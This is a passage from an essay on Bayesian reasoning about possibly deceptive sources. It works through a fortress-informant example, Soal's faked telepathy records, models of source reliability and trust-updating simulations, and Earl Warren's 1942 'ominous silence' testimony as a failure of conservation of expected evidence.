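Jaynes admits his analysis is still rather naive, because it treats the guesses as independent. After a few hundred trials with a steady excess of hits, anyone would suspect an unknown systematic cause and expect the excess to continue. He says allowing for this would change the numbers but not the general conclusion.

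### The limit on repetition

The same cancellation limits what the informant at the fortress can achieve by repeating himself. Suppose he says "abandoned" on n nights. Let A be the probability that an honest man would say this n times if the garrison had gone, and E the probability that an honest man would say it n times by mistake if it had not. Let B be the probability that a planted man would say it n times with the garrison still inside. As before, a planted man never says it when the garrison has gone. The posterior odds that the garrison has gone are

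P(H) P(honest) A / {P(not-H) [P(planted) B + P(honest) E]}

Leaving out the honest mistakes, E, can only make the odds higher. If a planted man would send the same reports as readily as an honest one, A equals B and they cancel. So however many reports arrive, the odds cannot rise above

P(H) P(honest) / [P(not-H) P(planted)]

For the commander this is (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.999 × 0.05), or about 0.019, which is a probability of about 1.87%. The first report had already raised her probability from 0.1% to 1.83%. Seven nights of reports, or even seven hundred, can add no more than 0.04 of a percentage point. That gain comes from ruling out honest mistakes, since a man is unlikely to misread a dark wall every night, but the repeated reports don't help rule out a plant.

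Repetition is worth much more when plants are rare.

| Chance of a plant before he speaks | After one report | Upper limit with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 45% | 91% |

The upper limit is exactly one half when the chance of a plant equals the prior probability of the claim, here 1 in 1,000. So, as in Jaynes's condition, repetition can persuade the commander that the garrison has probably gone only if, before the informant spoke, she thought a plant was less likely than a departure.

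Repetition can even count against the claim. Suppose a planted man has orders to say "abandoned" every night, whereas an honest man says it only nine nights in ten because on the other night he can't get close enough to see. Each extra report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 0.9. The commander's probability for the claim is 1.7% after the first report and 0.66% after the tenth. After thirty in a row it is 0.08%, lower than before the man first spoke, because an honest man would almost certainly have failed to get close enough at least once by then. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analyse this effect in *Too good to be true* (2016), with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography. They observe that people often assume in good faith that their observations are independent, and rarely consider whether the whole system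 has failed.

### Laplace on extraordinary testimony

Jaynes credits the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace with noticing long before he did that a sensational report can discredit its author. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1814) also works out a limit for a case Richard Price had raised, in which a witness has money on one number. One number is drawn from a thousand, and the witness announces that his number has come up. If he lies one time in ten, and names his own number in one lie out of nine, his report is 7.5% likely to be true. His interest might also make him more likely to announce his number when it really is drawn, but even if he always did so, the probability would be at most 10/121, or about 8.3%.

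Laplace says that people who tell of miracles without an immense weight of testimony "decrease rather than augment the belief which they wish to inspire". Their stories make it very probable that they are mistaken or lying. Like Soal's results, such stories mainly reduce the credibility of the witness. The claim itself becomes less probable only if the source is anti-reliable. But if the informant at the fortress had told the commander earlier that the granary was full, the commander would now have reason to doubt that too.

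A very large promise can be suspicious in the same way as a very large number of hits. Laplace discusses an argument of Pascal's, which the mathematician John Craig had put into geometrical form. Witnesses say that God promises an infinity of happy lives to those who obey. However improbable their testimony is, its probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so it seems that everyone should obey. Laplace replies that lying witnesses would have the greatest interest in promising as much as possible. Suppose that a witness who lies would choose the largest available promise half the time. If q is the prior probability that he lies, then for large N the probability that his promise of N lives is true is less than

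1 / (1 + Nq/2)

If q is 10%, the expected number of happy lives stays below 20 no matter how many he promises, because the promise becomes less credible about as fast as the number grows.

### How one report can drive people apart

Two people can hear the same report, reason correctly and disagree much more than they did before. XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* works through an example of Jaynes's in which a Mr N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly say so if it were true, but they disagree about how likely he would be to say so if the drug were safe.

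| Viewer | Thinks the drug safe, before | Chance that Mr N says this of a safe drug | Thinks the drug safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts Mr N | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Mildly distrusts him, and already doubts the drug | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Strongly distrusts him | 90% | 99% | 90% |

The first and third viewers agreed about the drug before the broadcast and now differ by 82 percentage points, while the first and second now nearly agree after disagreeing sharply. The same announcement can also move beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose a fourth viewer, also 90% sure at first that the drug is safe, believes that Mr N sells a rival drug with the same active ingredient. This viewer thinks Mr N would attack a safe competitor with probability 0.99, but would speak up only half the time if the ingredient were dangerous, for fear of damaging his own product. On hearing the announcement, the fourth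 viewer should become about 95% sure that the drug is safe.

More reports from the same person can widen such a gap. Suppose one officer in the commander's camp is certain that the informant is honest, and another allows a 5% chance that he is a plant. After his first report, the first officer puts the chance that the garrison has left at 47%, and the second puts it at 1.8%. If an honest informant's mistakes on different nights are independent, his second report raises these figures to 99.9% and 1.87%. The first officer will think her colleague is ignoring growing evidence, much as the telepathy researchers thought of Jaynes. But the officers disagree about whether the informant is honest, and more reports from him cannot settle that.

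### Soal's altered records

Deception was the right explanation in Soal's case, although the best-known proof concerns another subject, Basil Shackleton, whom he tested before he worked with Stewart. Shackleton seemed able to name a card before anyone had looked at it. Scott, a statistician who helped to expose that series, describes it in *S.G. Soal* (1988). Soal brought in many witnesses, and after each session he posted copies of the score sheets to the philosopher C. D. Broad in Cambridge. His published report said that the originals were in an archive, but in 1956 he had to admit that he had lost them. Four years later he disclosed that a participant had reported seeing him change 1s into 4s and 5s. He had previously kept her story out of print by threatening to sue for libel.

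In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical signs of such changes in three of the 40 sittings, including the one she had described. In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick showed that Soal had reused long runs of target digits, sometimes inserting extra digits, and that the extra digits were nearly always hits. The Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal* confirms that Markwick's critique dealt with the Shackleton score sheets.

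According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, Markwick and the researcher Donald West began to examine the Stewart records in 2000 and published their findings in 2018, fifteen years after Jaynes's book. They found that most of the score sheets and nearly all of the guess sheets were modified copies, some with crude imitations of witnesses' signatures. Soal had made the copies in the 1950s, and when he dated sheets from the 1940s he sometimes wrote "50" for the year and crossed it out. On the score sheets that seemed to be originals, Markwick found that some of the digits that produced hits differed from the rest in ink or alignment. West, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, concludes that nobody can trust any of the Stewart experiments and that Stewart was herself a victim of Soal's manipulation.

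The inserted digits and forged signatures could expose Soal because telepathy would not explain them, but the number of hits could not, because a fraud can produce as many hits as a telepath. Soal's precautions were also weaker evidence than they seemed, since readers knew about many of them only from Soal, and a dishonest experimenter can invent precautions as easily as hits. For the Stewart tests, Soal replaced his earlier collaborator with a former student, saying he preferred "an atmosphere free from suspicion".

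### True reports that people disbelieved

Soal's exposure does not show that Jaynes's reasoning is reliable, because someone who rejected every implausible report on principle would also have been right about Soal. Jaynes's reasoning can also lead people to reject true reports, and he gives two examples.

The first is meteorites. Jaynes says educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. Linda Hall Library's *Jean-Baptiste Biot* notes that such reports were not unusual but usually came from peasants, so scholars often discounted them. A scholar who thought country people readily passed on tall stories would have learned very little from another village's story.

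On 26 April 1803, stones fell on the town of L'Aigle in Normandy, more than 3,000 of them according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Didn't Believe in Meteorites Until 1803*. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated and found two kinds of evidence. The first was the stones themselves, which were unlike anything from the local mines, foundries and factories but resembled stones from a fall at Barbotan in 1790. The second was testimony from witnesses in many walks of life, and Biot thought it ridiculous to suppose that they had all conspired to invent the event. Ybarra (2018), in *L'Aigle Meteorite Fall of 1803*, adds that he considered the witnesses' credibility and possible biases. Superstition could easily have produced the old stories of falling stones, but neither superstition nor a hoax could easily have supplied thousands of stones foreign to the area.

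Historians disagree about how sudden the change of mind was. Linda Hall Library says that before L'Aigle hardly anyone thought meteorites came from space, and that afterwards nearly everyone did. Ybarra describes Biot's report as the last part of a longer case. In 1794 the physicist Ernst Chladni had argued that the stones came from space, and in 1802 chemists had found that they differed from rocks on Earth. Meteorite Times' *Siena, Wold Cottage, L’Aigle, Soldani, Chladni, Baptiste-Biot, King and Howard* gives the historian Ursula Marvin's view that the decisive event was a fall nine years before L'Aigle, near Siena, Italy, where many people saw it, including English visitors.

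Jaynes's second example comes from his own experience. In 1987 G. L. Bretthorst completed a doctoral thesis on estimating the frequencies in signals that change over time, such as the fading signals in nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists use to study molecules. He and Jaynes found that a Bayesian method separated the frequencies better than the standard method, the Fourier transform. Jaynes thinks other researchers would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement. But they reported an improvement of orders of magnitude, and their audience thought it more probable that they were "irresponsible charlatans" than that any new method was so good.

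They eventually won people over by publishing many worked analyses and giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data. A charlatan who publishes impressive results on data he has chosen can't easily write a program that performs as well on data he has never seen. This account comes from Jaynes, who took part in the dispute, so it is weak evidence about why his critics doubted him, but it does show what kind of demonstration can get past the limit.

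### Does this reasoning license dogmatism?

If the mere possibility of fraud can outweigh odds of 10^136 to 1, anyone can seemingly dismiss any unwelcome result by imagining a fraud. Critics made a similar complaint about George Price, a scientist at the University of Minnesota who argued in *Science* in 1955 that readers should not accept Soal's results as proof of telepathy because Soal could have faked them. Meehl and Scriven replied in *Compatibility of Science and ESP* that Price's case rested on two hypotheses: that extrasensory perception (ESP) is incompatible with modern science, and that modern science is complete and correct. They said he had defended only the first.

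Price, in *Where Is the Definitive Experiment*, rejected that reading and repeated that the only answer that would impress him was "an adequate experiment". The Parapsychology Foundation records that he had proposed "fraud-proof" tests, which he thought would convince even the most pigheaded critics if they succeeded. So he had named the evidence that would change his mind. (He later relented and published an *Apology to Rhine and Soal* in *Science* in 1972, six years before Markwick's discovery.)

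Jaynes answers the charge of dogmatism in much the same way. He says that he did not start by declaring telepathy impossible, and a prior of 1 in 10 billion is not zero. The limit also applies only to evidence that a deceiver could produce equally well. Any other evidence multiplies the odds by

P(evidence | claim true, source honest) / P(evidence | claim false, source planted)

This ratio is 1 for a repeated report, but it can be very large for evidence that a deceiver would struggle to fake. In the example with a hundred deceptions, the probability of telepathy stayed at one in a million. Passing a test that was a billion times more likely to succeed with real telepathy than with any of the deceptions would raise it to 99.9%. The commander needs much weaker evidence. If her informant offers proof that an honest man is fifty times as likely to supply as a planted one, her estimate rises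 from 1.87% to about 49%.

Laplace could be persuaded in the same sense. He would not believe a man who said he had thrown a hundred dice and they had all landed on the same face. If he had seen it himself, he would still have examined the circumstances and asked other witnesses, to be sure there had been no hallucination or trick. After that, he says, he would accept it without hesitation, however improbable it was.

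The objection still has some force because the priors are a matter of judgement. Jaynes reports that he finds each of his deception hypotheses more plausible than telepathy, but he does not try to measure how often experimenters cheat or make mistakes. A reader determined not to believe could set the priors for deception as high as he liked, and think of a new deception whenever someone ruled out the others. A reader can guard against this by deciding, before he sees the result, how probable he thinks deception is in total, including the kinds he has not thought of. Each deception that an experimenter rules out must then reduce that total.

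## Judging the claim and the source at the same time

The commander initially put the chance that her informant was a plant at 5%. His first report raised it to 96%, although she had never caught him lying and had no track record to check. She judged him by his report while also using her opinion of him to decide how far to believe it. Bayes' theorem lets her do this without circularity if she revises both opinions in a single calculation. If she keeps them as two separate probabilities, she will still assess the first report correctly but may badly misjudge the second.

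### Known outcomes and current beliefs

The safest way to judge a source's reliability is to compare its reports with what happened. The makers of a pregnancy test can wait to see which women have babies. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, call this outcome-based estimation. They contrast it with expectation-based updating, where the agent doesn't know the outcome and compares the report with what she already believes. Their example is a woman who sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that vaccines cause autism. She thinks this is false, so she trusts him less. If she had thought him highly reliable, she should also find the claim a little more likely than before.

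The line between the two methods is not perfectly sharp. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) points out that nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a growing belly and later a baby, so even an "outcome" rests on some trust in observation. The difference is still large in practice, because the commander can rely only on her expectations until someone looks inside the fortress.

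The news-station experiment by Schulz and colleagues shows how much good feedback matters. In each round, five experts from a station each endorsed a blue or a green policy, and participants had to say which policy was better. At the lying station, each expert endorsed the worse policy three times in four. In the first version, 123 Americans were told the right answer after every round. Over 28 rounds, they learned to treat the lying station's endorsements as evidence for the opposite policy, and by the end they were almost as accurate with that station as with the helpful one.

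In the second version, 111 people saw the verdicts of an independent panel instead of the right answer. The panel's majority was right about 90% of the time, and participants knew how accurate its members were. Even so, the lying station misled them so much that they did worse than chance in the first half of the rounds and only about as well as chance in the second half. Most also failed to notice that another station was biased towards blue. The commander has no independent panel, so she should expect to learn about her informant even more slowly.

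### A source that is reliable or random

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of expectation-based updating in 2003. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or a randomiser, which asserts the claim with some fixed probability whether or not it is true. Let h be the listener's probability for the claim, r her probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that a randomiser asserts the claim. After the source asserts it, the new probabilities are

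h′ = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

r′ = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose a shepherd tells the commander that the bridge behind her army has collapsed. Before his report, she thought a collapse was 10% likely (h = 0.1) and gave him a 60% chance of being reliable. If a randomiser would make this claim with probability a = 0.5, her probability that the bridge is down rises to 31%, and her trust in the shepherd falls to 23%. In general, trust in the source rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is smaller.

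Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that no real witness answers by tossing a coin, but they defend the model as a minimal one for a listener who has no idea how an unreliable source produces its reports. The coin-toss assumption matters a lot when the source speaks more than once. If the shepherd says the same thing five times, the commander should be 84% sure that the bridge is down, because a coin rarely lands the same way five times in a row. If he contradicts himself even once, he cannot be perfectly reliable, so her trust in him drops to zero and her belief that the bridge is down returns to 10%.

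A planted informant can be as consistent as an honest one. The model therefore gives consistency far more weight than it should have for someone who fears a trap, and it has no limit on repetition like the one at the fortress. In the model, a report can also never lower the listener's belief in what it claims, because the worst possible source is uninformative.

### A source that may be worse than random

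The philosopher Erik Olsson's model, published in 2011, allows for liars. The listener considers every possible reliability x from 0 to 1, where x is the probability that the source reports the truth. A perfect source has x = 1, a randomiser has x = 0.5, and a source with x = 0 always says the opposite of the truth. Her trust is a probability distribution τ(x) over these possibilities. If m is the mean of that distribution, then after the source asserts the claim

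h′ = mh / [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

τ′(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

If m is the listener's average trust in the source, the likelihood ratio of the report is m/(1 − m). She moves towards the claim if m is above one half, moves away from it if m is below one half, and does not change her belief if m is exactly one half.

The second equation shifts the distribution towards high reliability when the source says something she already thought probable, and towards low reliability when the source says something she doubted. Simulations of the model often start from the distribution τ(x) = 2x, which has a mean of two thirds and so represents mild trust. If the commander starts from this distribution and the shepherd tells her the bridge is down, her belief in that claim rises from 10% to 18%, and her mean trust in him falls from 67% to 55%.

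The listener's starting opinions can therefore decide whether a report counts as evidence for or against its claim. Merdes and colleagues find this troubling. Treating a report as evidence against its claim is correct if the listener has good grounds for thinking the source anti-reliable, as with the weatherman who wanted the golf course to himself. It is much harder to defend if her only grounds are that the source keeps disagreeing with her.

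### What goes wrong with two separate numbers

After the informant's first report, the commander correctly calculates a 1.83% probability that the garrison has gone and a 96.14% probability that the informant is a plant. If she keeps only these two figures and later wants the probability of a combination, such as an empty fortress and an honest informant, she will have to treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities.

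| Fortress | Informant | Joint update | Separate numbers, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Honest | 1.83% | 0.07% |
| Abandoned | Planted | 0% | 1.76% |
| Occupied | Honest | 2.03% | 3.79% |
| Occupied | Planted | 96.14% | 94.38% |

The problem is in the second row. A planted man in this example never says "abandoned" when the garrison has gone, so this report rules out that combination. Yet the separate numbers give it a probability of 1.76%, nearly all of the probability that the garrison has gone.

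The next night he says "abandoned" again. If the garrison has gone, he must be honest, and he repeats the report with probability 0.9. If it is still there, he is almost certainly a plant, and he repeats it with probability 0.88. The likelihood ratio in the joint update is therefore about 1.02, which raises the claim's probability from 1.83% to 1.87%.

The separate update treats him as 96% likely to be a plant even assuming the garrison has gone. The probability of a second report is then 0.0386 × 0.9, or about 0.035, if the fortress is empty, and about 0.87 if it is occupied. The likelihood ratio is 0.04, and the probability of the claim falls to 0.07%. This is below the commander's initial 0.1%, although she has heard only two reports that the garrison has left. A third report lowers the probability to about 1 in 1.7 million, while under the joint update it stays at 1.87%.

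Her mistake is to forget why she distrusts him. She concluded that he was probably a plant because the garrison was probably still inside. To weigh the second report, she also has to suppose that the garrison has gone, and in that case her reason for thinking him a plant no longer applies.

Separate updating also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose the commander gets two reports from the informant and one from the trustworthy scout, all saying that the fortress is empty. A joint update makes it 94% likely that the fortress is empty, whatever the order. With separate updating, she ends at 99.6% if the scout reports first and 40% if he reports last. If he reports between the informant's two reports, she will temporarily think it 94% likely that the garrison has gone and 96% likely that the informant is a plant, which cannot both be right. With a joint update, the scout's support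 for the informant's story would have cut the probability of a plant from 96% to about 5.5%.

The same thing happens in the Olsson model if the shepherd keeps repeating that the bridge is down. With the starting trust used above, the correct likelihood ratio for n identical reports is n + 1. Researchers usually run the model one report at a time, feeding the updated belief and trust into the next step as if the two were independent.

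| Reports that the bridge is down | Joint update | Separate update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 31% | 19% |
| 4 | 36% | 14% |

After two reports, the separate updater's trust has dropped to 47%. From then on she takes each further report as evidence that the bridge is standing, although the shepherd has only repeated himself.

### Simulated agents that revise their trust

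An error in a worked example might not matter much in general, and simulations can show how well separate updaters do across a wide range of sources. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) reports such simulations with the Olsson model. Merdes and colleagues later repeated them with a version of the Bovens–Hartmann model that handles one report at a time.

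An agent received ten reports from one source about a single claim, and after each report it revised its belief in the claim and its trust in the source. The simulations varied both the source's true reliability and how often claims of this kind were true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, giving 441 combinations with 1,000 runs of each. The agents started with a belief of 50% and a mean trust of about two thirds. For comparison, a fixed-trust agent assumed throughout that the source was right 66% of the time. The score was the squared difference between the agent's final belief and the truth.

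All three agents did about equally well. When the source's accuracy was well above chance, the trust-updating Olsson agent did slightly worse than the agent that learned nothing about its source.

The equations suggest two reasons. An agent that starts with 50% belief in a claim cannot learn about the source from the first report, because a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to make it. But the report does change the agent's belief, and the agent then trusts the source more or less depending on whether its later reports agree with its early ones. If the early reports were wrong, the agent will distrust the correct ones that follow. Revising trust in a good source also helps little. If nine reports out of ten are right, a fixed trust of 66% already gives odds of about 200 to 1 in favour of the truth.

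All the agents failed against anti-reliable sources, including the Olsson agent, which could in principle represent a liar. A source that always lies is consistent, and an agent that began with mild trust takes this consistency as a sign of reliability. After ten unanimous lies, the fixed-trust agent is 99.9% sure of the falsehood. A joint update from the Olsson agent's starting point would stop at 92%, which is less overconfident but still wrong. Starting from neutrality doesn't help, because an Olsson agent with a mean trust of exactly one half learns nothing about the claim from anything the source says.

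Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow also told the agents how often claims of this kind were true. If such claims are rarely true and a source keeps asserting them, the agent has a reason to suspect the source. The Olsson agent's estimates of reliability now came close to the truth, at least when the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. It also coped noticeably better with liars than the other agents did, although its errors remained large in many settings. But it did worse than before with very reliable sources, because it relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports. An agent with strong expectations can catch liars, but it will also dismiss honest sources who report something unusual.

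Von Sydow and colleagues followed groups of 50 agents over 50 rounds as they judged a claim that was always true. Agents in some groups could talk to each other. An agent with fixed trust returns to its starting belief after hearing one report for a claim and one against it, but an agent that updates its trust usually does not. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents who both talked and updated their trust were closest to the truth for about the first 20 rounds. Agents who talked but kept their trust fixed then overtook them. Some of the trust-updating groups had split permanently into two camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence for the opposite, even though no agent had a motive to favor either belief.

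### How people judge surprising sources

People revise their trust in this way, at least in part. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate sources and claims from 0 to 10. Some read that Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough. Others read that he recommended valium, or that Michael was a drug addict. Similar texts covered other topics.

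In one experiment, 131 people rated a source's reliability before and after learning what he had said. An expected claim raised his rating by 0.45 points on average, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. A repeat with 79 people found a similar rise for expected claims, 0.51 points, but a fall of only 0.20 for unexpected ones, too small to distinguish from no change. The second group had found the unexpected claims less far-fetched to begin with, rating them 4.31 out of 10 for convincingness, compared with 2.96 in the first group. This may account for some of the difference.

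In a further experiment, 416 people read one claim by a source and then rated a second, neutral claim by the same source, for example about a new heart medicine, without any mention of reliability. They found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing if the first had been expected than if it had been unexpected. So a strange remark about coughs can make a speaker somewhat less credible on other subjects, even when nobody has asked the listener to assess the speaker.

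Collins and colleagues also found that a reliable source made claims more convincing, by 1.84 points among 99 people and 2.23 points in a repeat with 79. An unreliable source made claims less convincing than they had been with no source, by 0.72 and 1.73 points. The Olsson model allows for this drop and the Bovens–Hartmann model does not, so Collins and colleagues see it as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable. Another possible explanation is that people mark a claim down for lack of better support. Someone who learns that a drug addict recommends valium for a cough, for example, may wonder why no doctor does. Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments from ignorance may play a part.

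Deliberate deception seems harder to reason about than ordinary unreliability. Pilditch and colleagues gave 59 of their participants a version of the police case in which the two possibly corrupt inspectors contradicted each other. The contradiction proved they were honest, because two informed liars would have told the same lie. The probability of corruption should therefore have fallen from 10% to zero, but the average answer was 24.6%. Participants apparently took the disagreement as a sign that something was wrong, which is a natural reaction but wrong here.

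Participants did better once independent evidence arrived. A forensic expert and then an eyewitness gave reports that supported or contradicted the inspectors, and at each stage participants said whether the probability of corruption had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Between 56% and 77% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Before the independent reports, no group had done reliably better than guessing. Participants' numerical estimates were often still poor, but they understood that support from an independent witness should make a suspected liar look more honest. The separate update leaves out this increase in the informant's apparent honesty when the scout confirms the informant's story.

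Suspicion can also change what people do without improving their judgement. *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a 2007 talk by the psychologist Barbara Spellman, describes experiments in which people chose between a certain prize of gold pieces and an 80% chance of a larger one. They were more reluctant to gamble when the uncertainty came from a source trying to deceive them than when the source simply didn't know. In Spellman's view, suspicion made them "more conservative" but not more vigilant.

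### Partial trust without giving up Bayes

People who trust a source less when its report surprises them may seem to break the rules of probability. Noor and Yang ask how much of this behaviour is consistent with Bayes' theorem. They first list properties of choice that together imply Bayesian updating with complete trust in the stated description of the source. One of these, which they call homogeneity, is that making a signal proportionally rarer in every state of the world changes nothing. They then drop this property and keep the rest.

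They prove that an agent who gives up complete trust but keeps the other properties must still apply Bayes' theorem, only to a mixture of the stated account and some alternative. The commander has done this since the first night.

The most important property they keep is a version of the sure-thing principle. If an agent would prefer one bet to another whichever of the two accounts of the source she learned was right, she should also prefer it before she learns which. Someone who violates this can lose money for certain. A bookmaker charges her a small fee to switch to the second bet while she is unsure, then tells her which account is right and lets her switch back. Noor and Yang warn that an agent who changes her trust or her alternative account to suit each new announcement may expose herself to such a loss.

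Partial trust can also produce something like confirmation bias. Suppose a student is 90% sure that her research is strong. Her adviser's feedback matches the quality of the work 90% of the time, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. Praise raises her confidence to 95%, and criticism lowers it to 79%. Criticism also lowers her trust in him from 50% to 26%, because she would expect an accurate adviser to praise her work. If 90% of students like her have strong research, their average confidence after feedback will be nearly 93%. Each student applies Bayes' theorem correctly to her own assumptions, but on average they become overconfident because they underestimate the adviser's accuracy.

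Noor and Yang's main theorem concerns a single signal. When they consider two, they treat each as a separate draw from the mixture. That would be right for the commander if a different man came each night, each with his own 5% chance of being a plant. Two such men saying "abandoned" would raise her probability to about 26%, but the same two reports from one man leave it at 1.87%. She therefore can't just apply the one-report rule twice, and has to keep track of which man made each report.

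### Is the shortcut good enough?

Merdes and colleagues give a reasonable defence of separate updating. To do better, an agent would have to foresee everything a source might later say, or remember every report and recalculate from scratch whenever a new one arrived. People can't do this for every acquaintance. With 20 informants, each honest or planted, and ten claims, each true or false, a full joint update covers 2^30 combinations, or about a billion, while separate updating needs only 30 numbers. Shortcuts that wrongly assume independence also often work surprisingly well in machine learning.

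Von Sydow and colleagues add that it can be worth giving up some accuracy for speed. When told there is a tiger in the forest, an agent who quickly becomes confident enough to run may do better than one whose beliefs are more accurate in the long run. They admit that they disagree among themselves about how much this is worth.

Merdes and colleagues also object that the joint update gives the same answer whether the reports arrive one by one or all together, so the agent's revised trust has no separate effect on it. Her original opinion of the source still affects the answer however many reports she hears. This is true when one source reports on one claim, but it is hard to count this as a fault, because repeated reports from a possible plant add almost nothing. The revised trust matters once the source turns to a different subject. If the informant next says that the enemy's cavalry has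 gone north, the commander should judge that report using a 96% probability that the informant is a plant.

The shortcut is exact in that case, provided the new claim is unrelated to the old one. It is also exact for the first report from any new source. A reader who hears each source once on each subject may therefore lose little by using it, although she will miss some connections. For example, if the commander later learned for certain that the informant was honest, she should return to his first report and raise the probability of the claim to 47%. If she kept separate numbers for the claim and the source, it would stay at 1.8%.

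In the simulations, though, separate updating did not prove worthwhile as a general policy. For an isolated agent with no outside knowledge, it was no more accurate than the simpler method of assuming that every source is right 66% of the time. Its worst errors come when one doubtful source keeps repeating one unlikely claim, and a joint update takes little computation in that case. With one informant and one fortress, the commander needs three probabilities rather than a billion combinations: that the garrison has gone, that the informant is a plant if it has, and that he is a plant if it hasn't. That is only one more probability than separate updating uses.

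## How reading contrary reports as traps stops learning

A commander who revises her beliefs about the fortress and the informant together can still stop learning. She might contradict herself by taking both a report and its absence as signs of a trap. She might believe in a trap so thorough that it would look exactly like an empty fortress. She might decide to discount contrary reports before they arrive, or be so afraid of a trap that she never goes to look. Only the contradiction is always irrational. She can do the other three without breaking the rules of probability, which makes them harder to notice.

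### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be any claim and E something the commander might observe tomorrow. Two lines of algebra connect her belief today with the beliefs she might hold tomorrow:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not-E) P(not-E)

The first line holds because E either happens or doesn't, and the second follows from the definition of conditional probability. Her belief today is therefore the average of her two possible beliefs tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation, and the LessWrong post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses the name in its title for it.

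Her current probability for H is a weighted average of the probabilities she would give it after seeing E and after not seeing E. So if seeing E would raise her probability for H, not seeing E must lower that probability. The two shifts, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must also balance. If she strongly expects E, seeing it can therefore raise her probability only a little, and not seeing it must lower her probability by much more.

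When the informant first comes to her, the commander thinks there is a 4.7% chance that he will say the garrison has "abandoned" its position. If he does, the probability that he is a plant rises from 5% to 96%. If he doesn't, it falls to about 0.5%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these two figures average 5%, the probability she started with. She therefore can't consistently treat the absence of that report as evidence that he is a cunning plant unless she would also trust him more if he made it.

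Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described a system of such reasoning in 1631. Accusers took a woman's wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches try to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted against her. Each inference can sound reasonable to someone who hears only that one, but Spee had met enough of the accused to know them all.

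### Earl Warren's ominous silence

A well-known modern example is Earl Warren's testimony to a congressional committee in February 1942, eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor. Warren, then attorney general of California, warned of sabotage by the state's nearly 100,000 residents of Japanese descent, two thirds of whom were born in the United States. Neither the FBI nor the military had found any evidence of sabotage (Los Angeles Times, 2021). In *National Defense Migration*, the published record of the hearings, Warren acknowledged that there had been none, but called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He said it convinced him, more than perhaps any other factor, that the enemy had timed the sabotage for a later date.

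People often cite this as a plain violation of conservation of expected evidence. If quiet is a sign of a plot, sabotage would have to be a sign that there was no plot, and it is hard to imagine Warren finding sabotage reassuring. But Warren was talking about a single coordinated strike, and small acts of sabotage would indeed be evidence against a plan of that kind. When the committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs waiting for an attack on the coast would be foolish to reveal themselves early, Warren agreed. He said sporadic sabotage would have put the public and the authorities so much on the alert that no real fifth column could operate when the attack came.

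So there are at least three possibilities to compare. The starting figures here are invented and are based on the assumption that scattered saboteurs would have had only a 10% chance of doing nothing noticeable in eleven weeks.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of eleven quiet weeks | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 90% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Scattered sabotage | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| One timed strike | 5% | 100% | 5.2% |

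The quiet does make a timed strike more probable, so Warren was not necessarily incoherent. But the increase is tiny, and it happens only because scattered sabotage becomes less likely. The odds of no plot against a timed strike stay at 18 to 1, because people who are planning nothing are at least as quiet as people who are waiting. The probability of either kind of sabotage falls from 10% to 5.8%. Quiet could be strong evidence for a timed strike only if it were much more likely with a plot than without one. Warren's confidence must have come from somewhere else, and he had already told the committee that anyone who thought the enemy had not planned sabotage was living in "a fool's paradise".

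Warren treated another silence in a similar way. When a congressman asked whether there was any way to tell who was loyal, Warren said there was none. He added that he had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversion or disloyalty, and all of them had said no. He found this almost unbelievable, because German and Italian residents were eager to inform. But people who know of no plots have nothing to report, and a report of one would have been evidence of disloyalty too, so it is difficult to see what these residents could have done to count in their favour.

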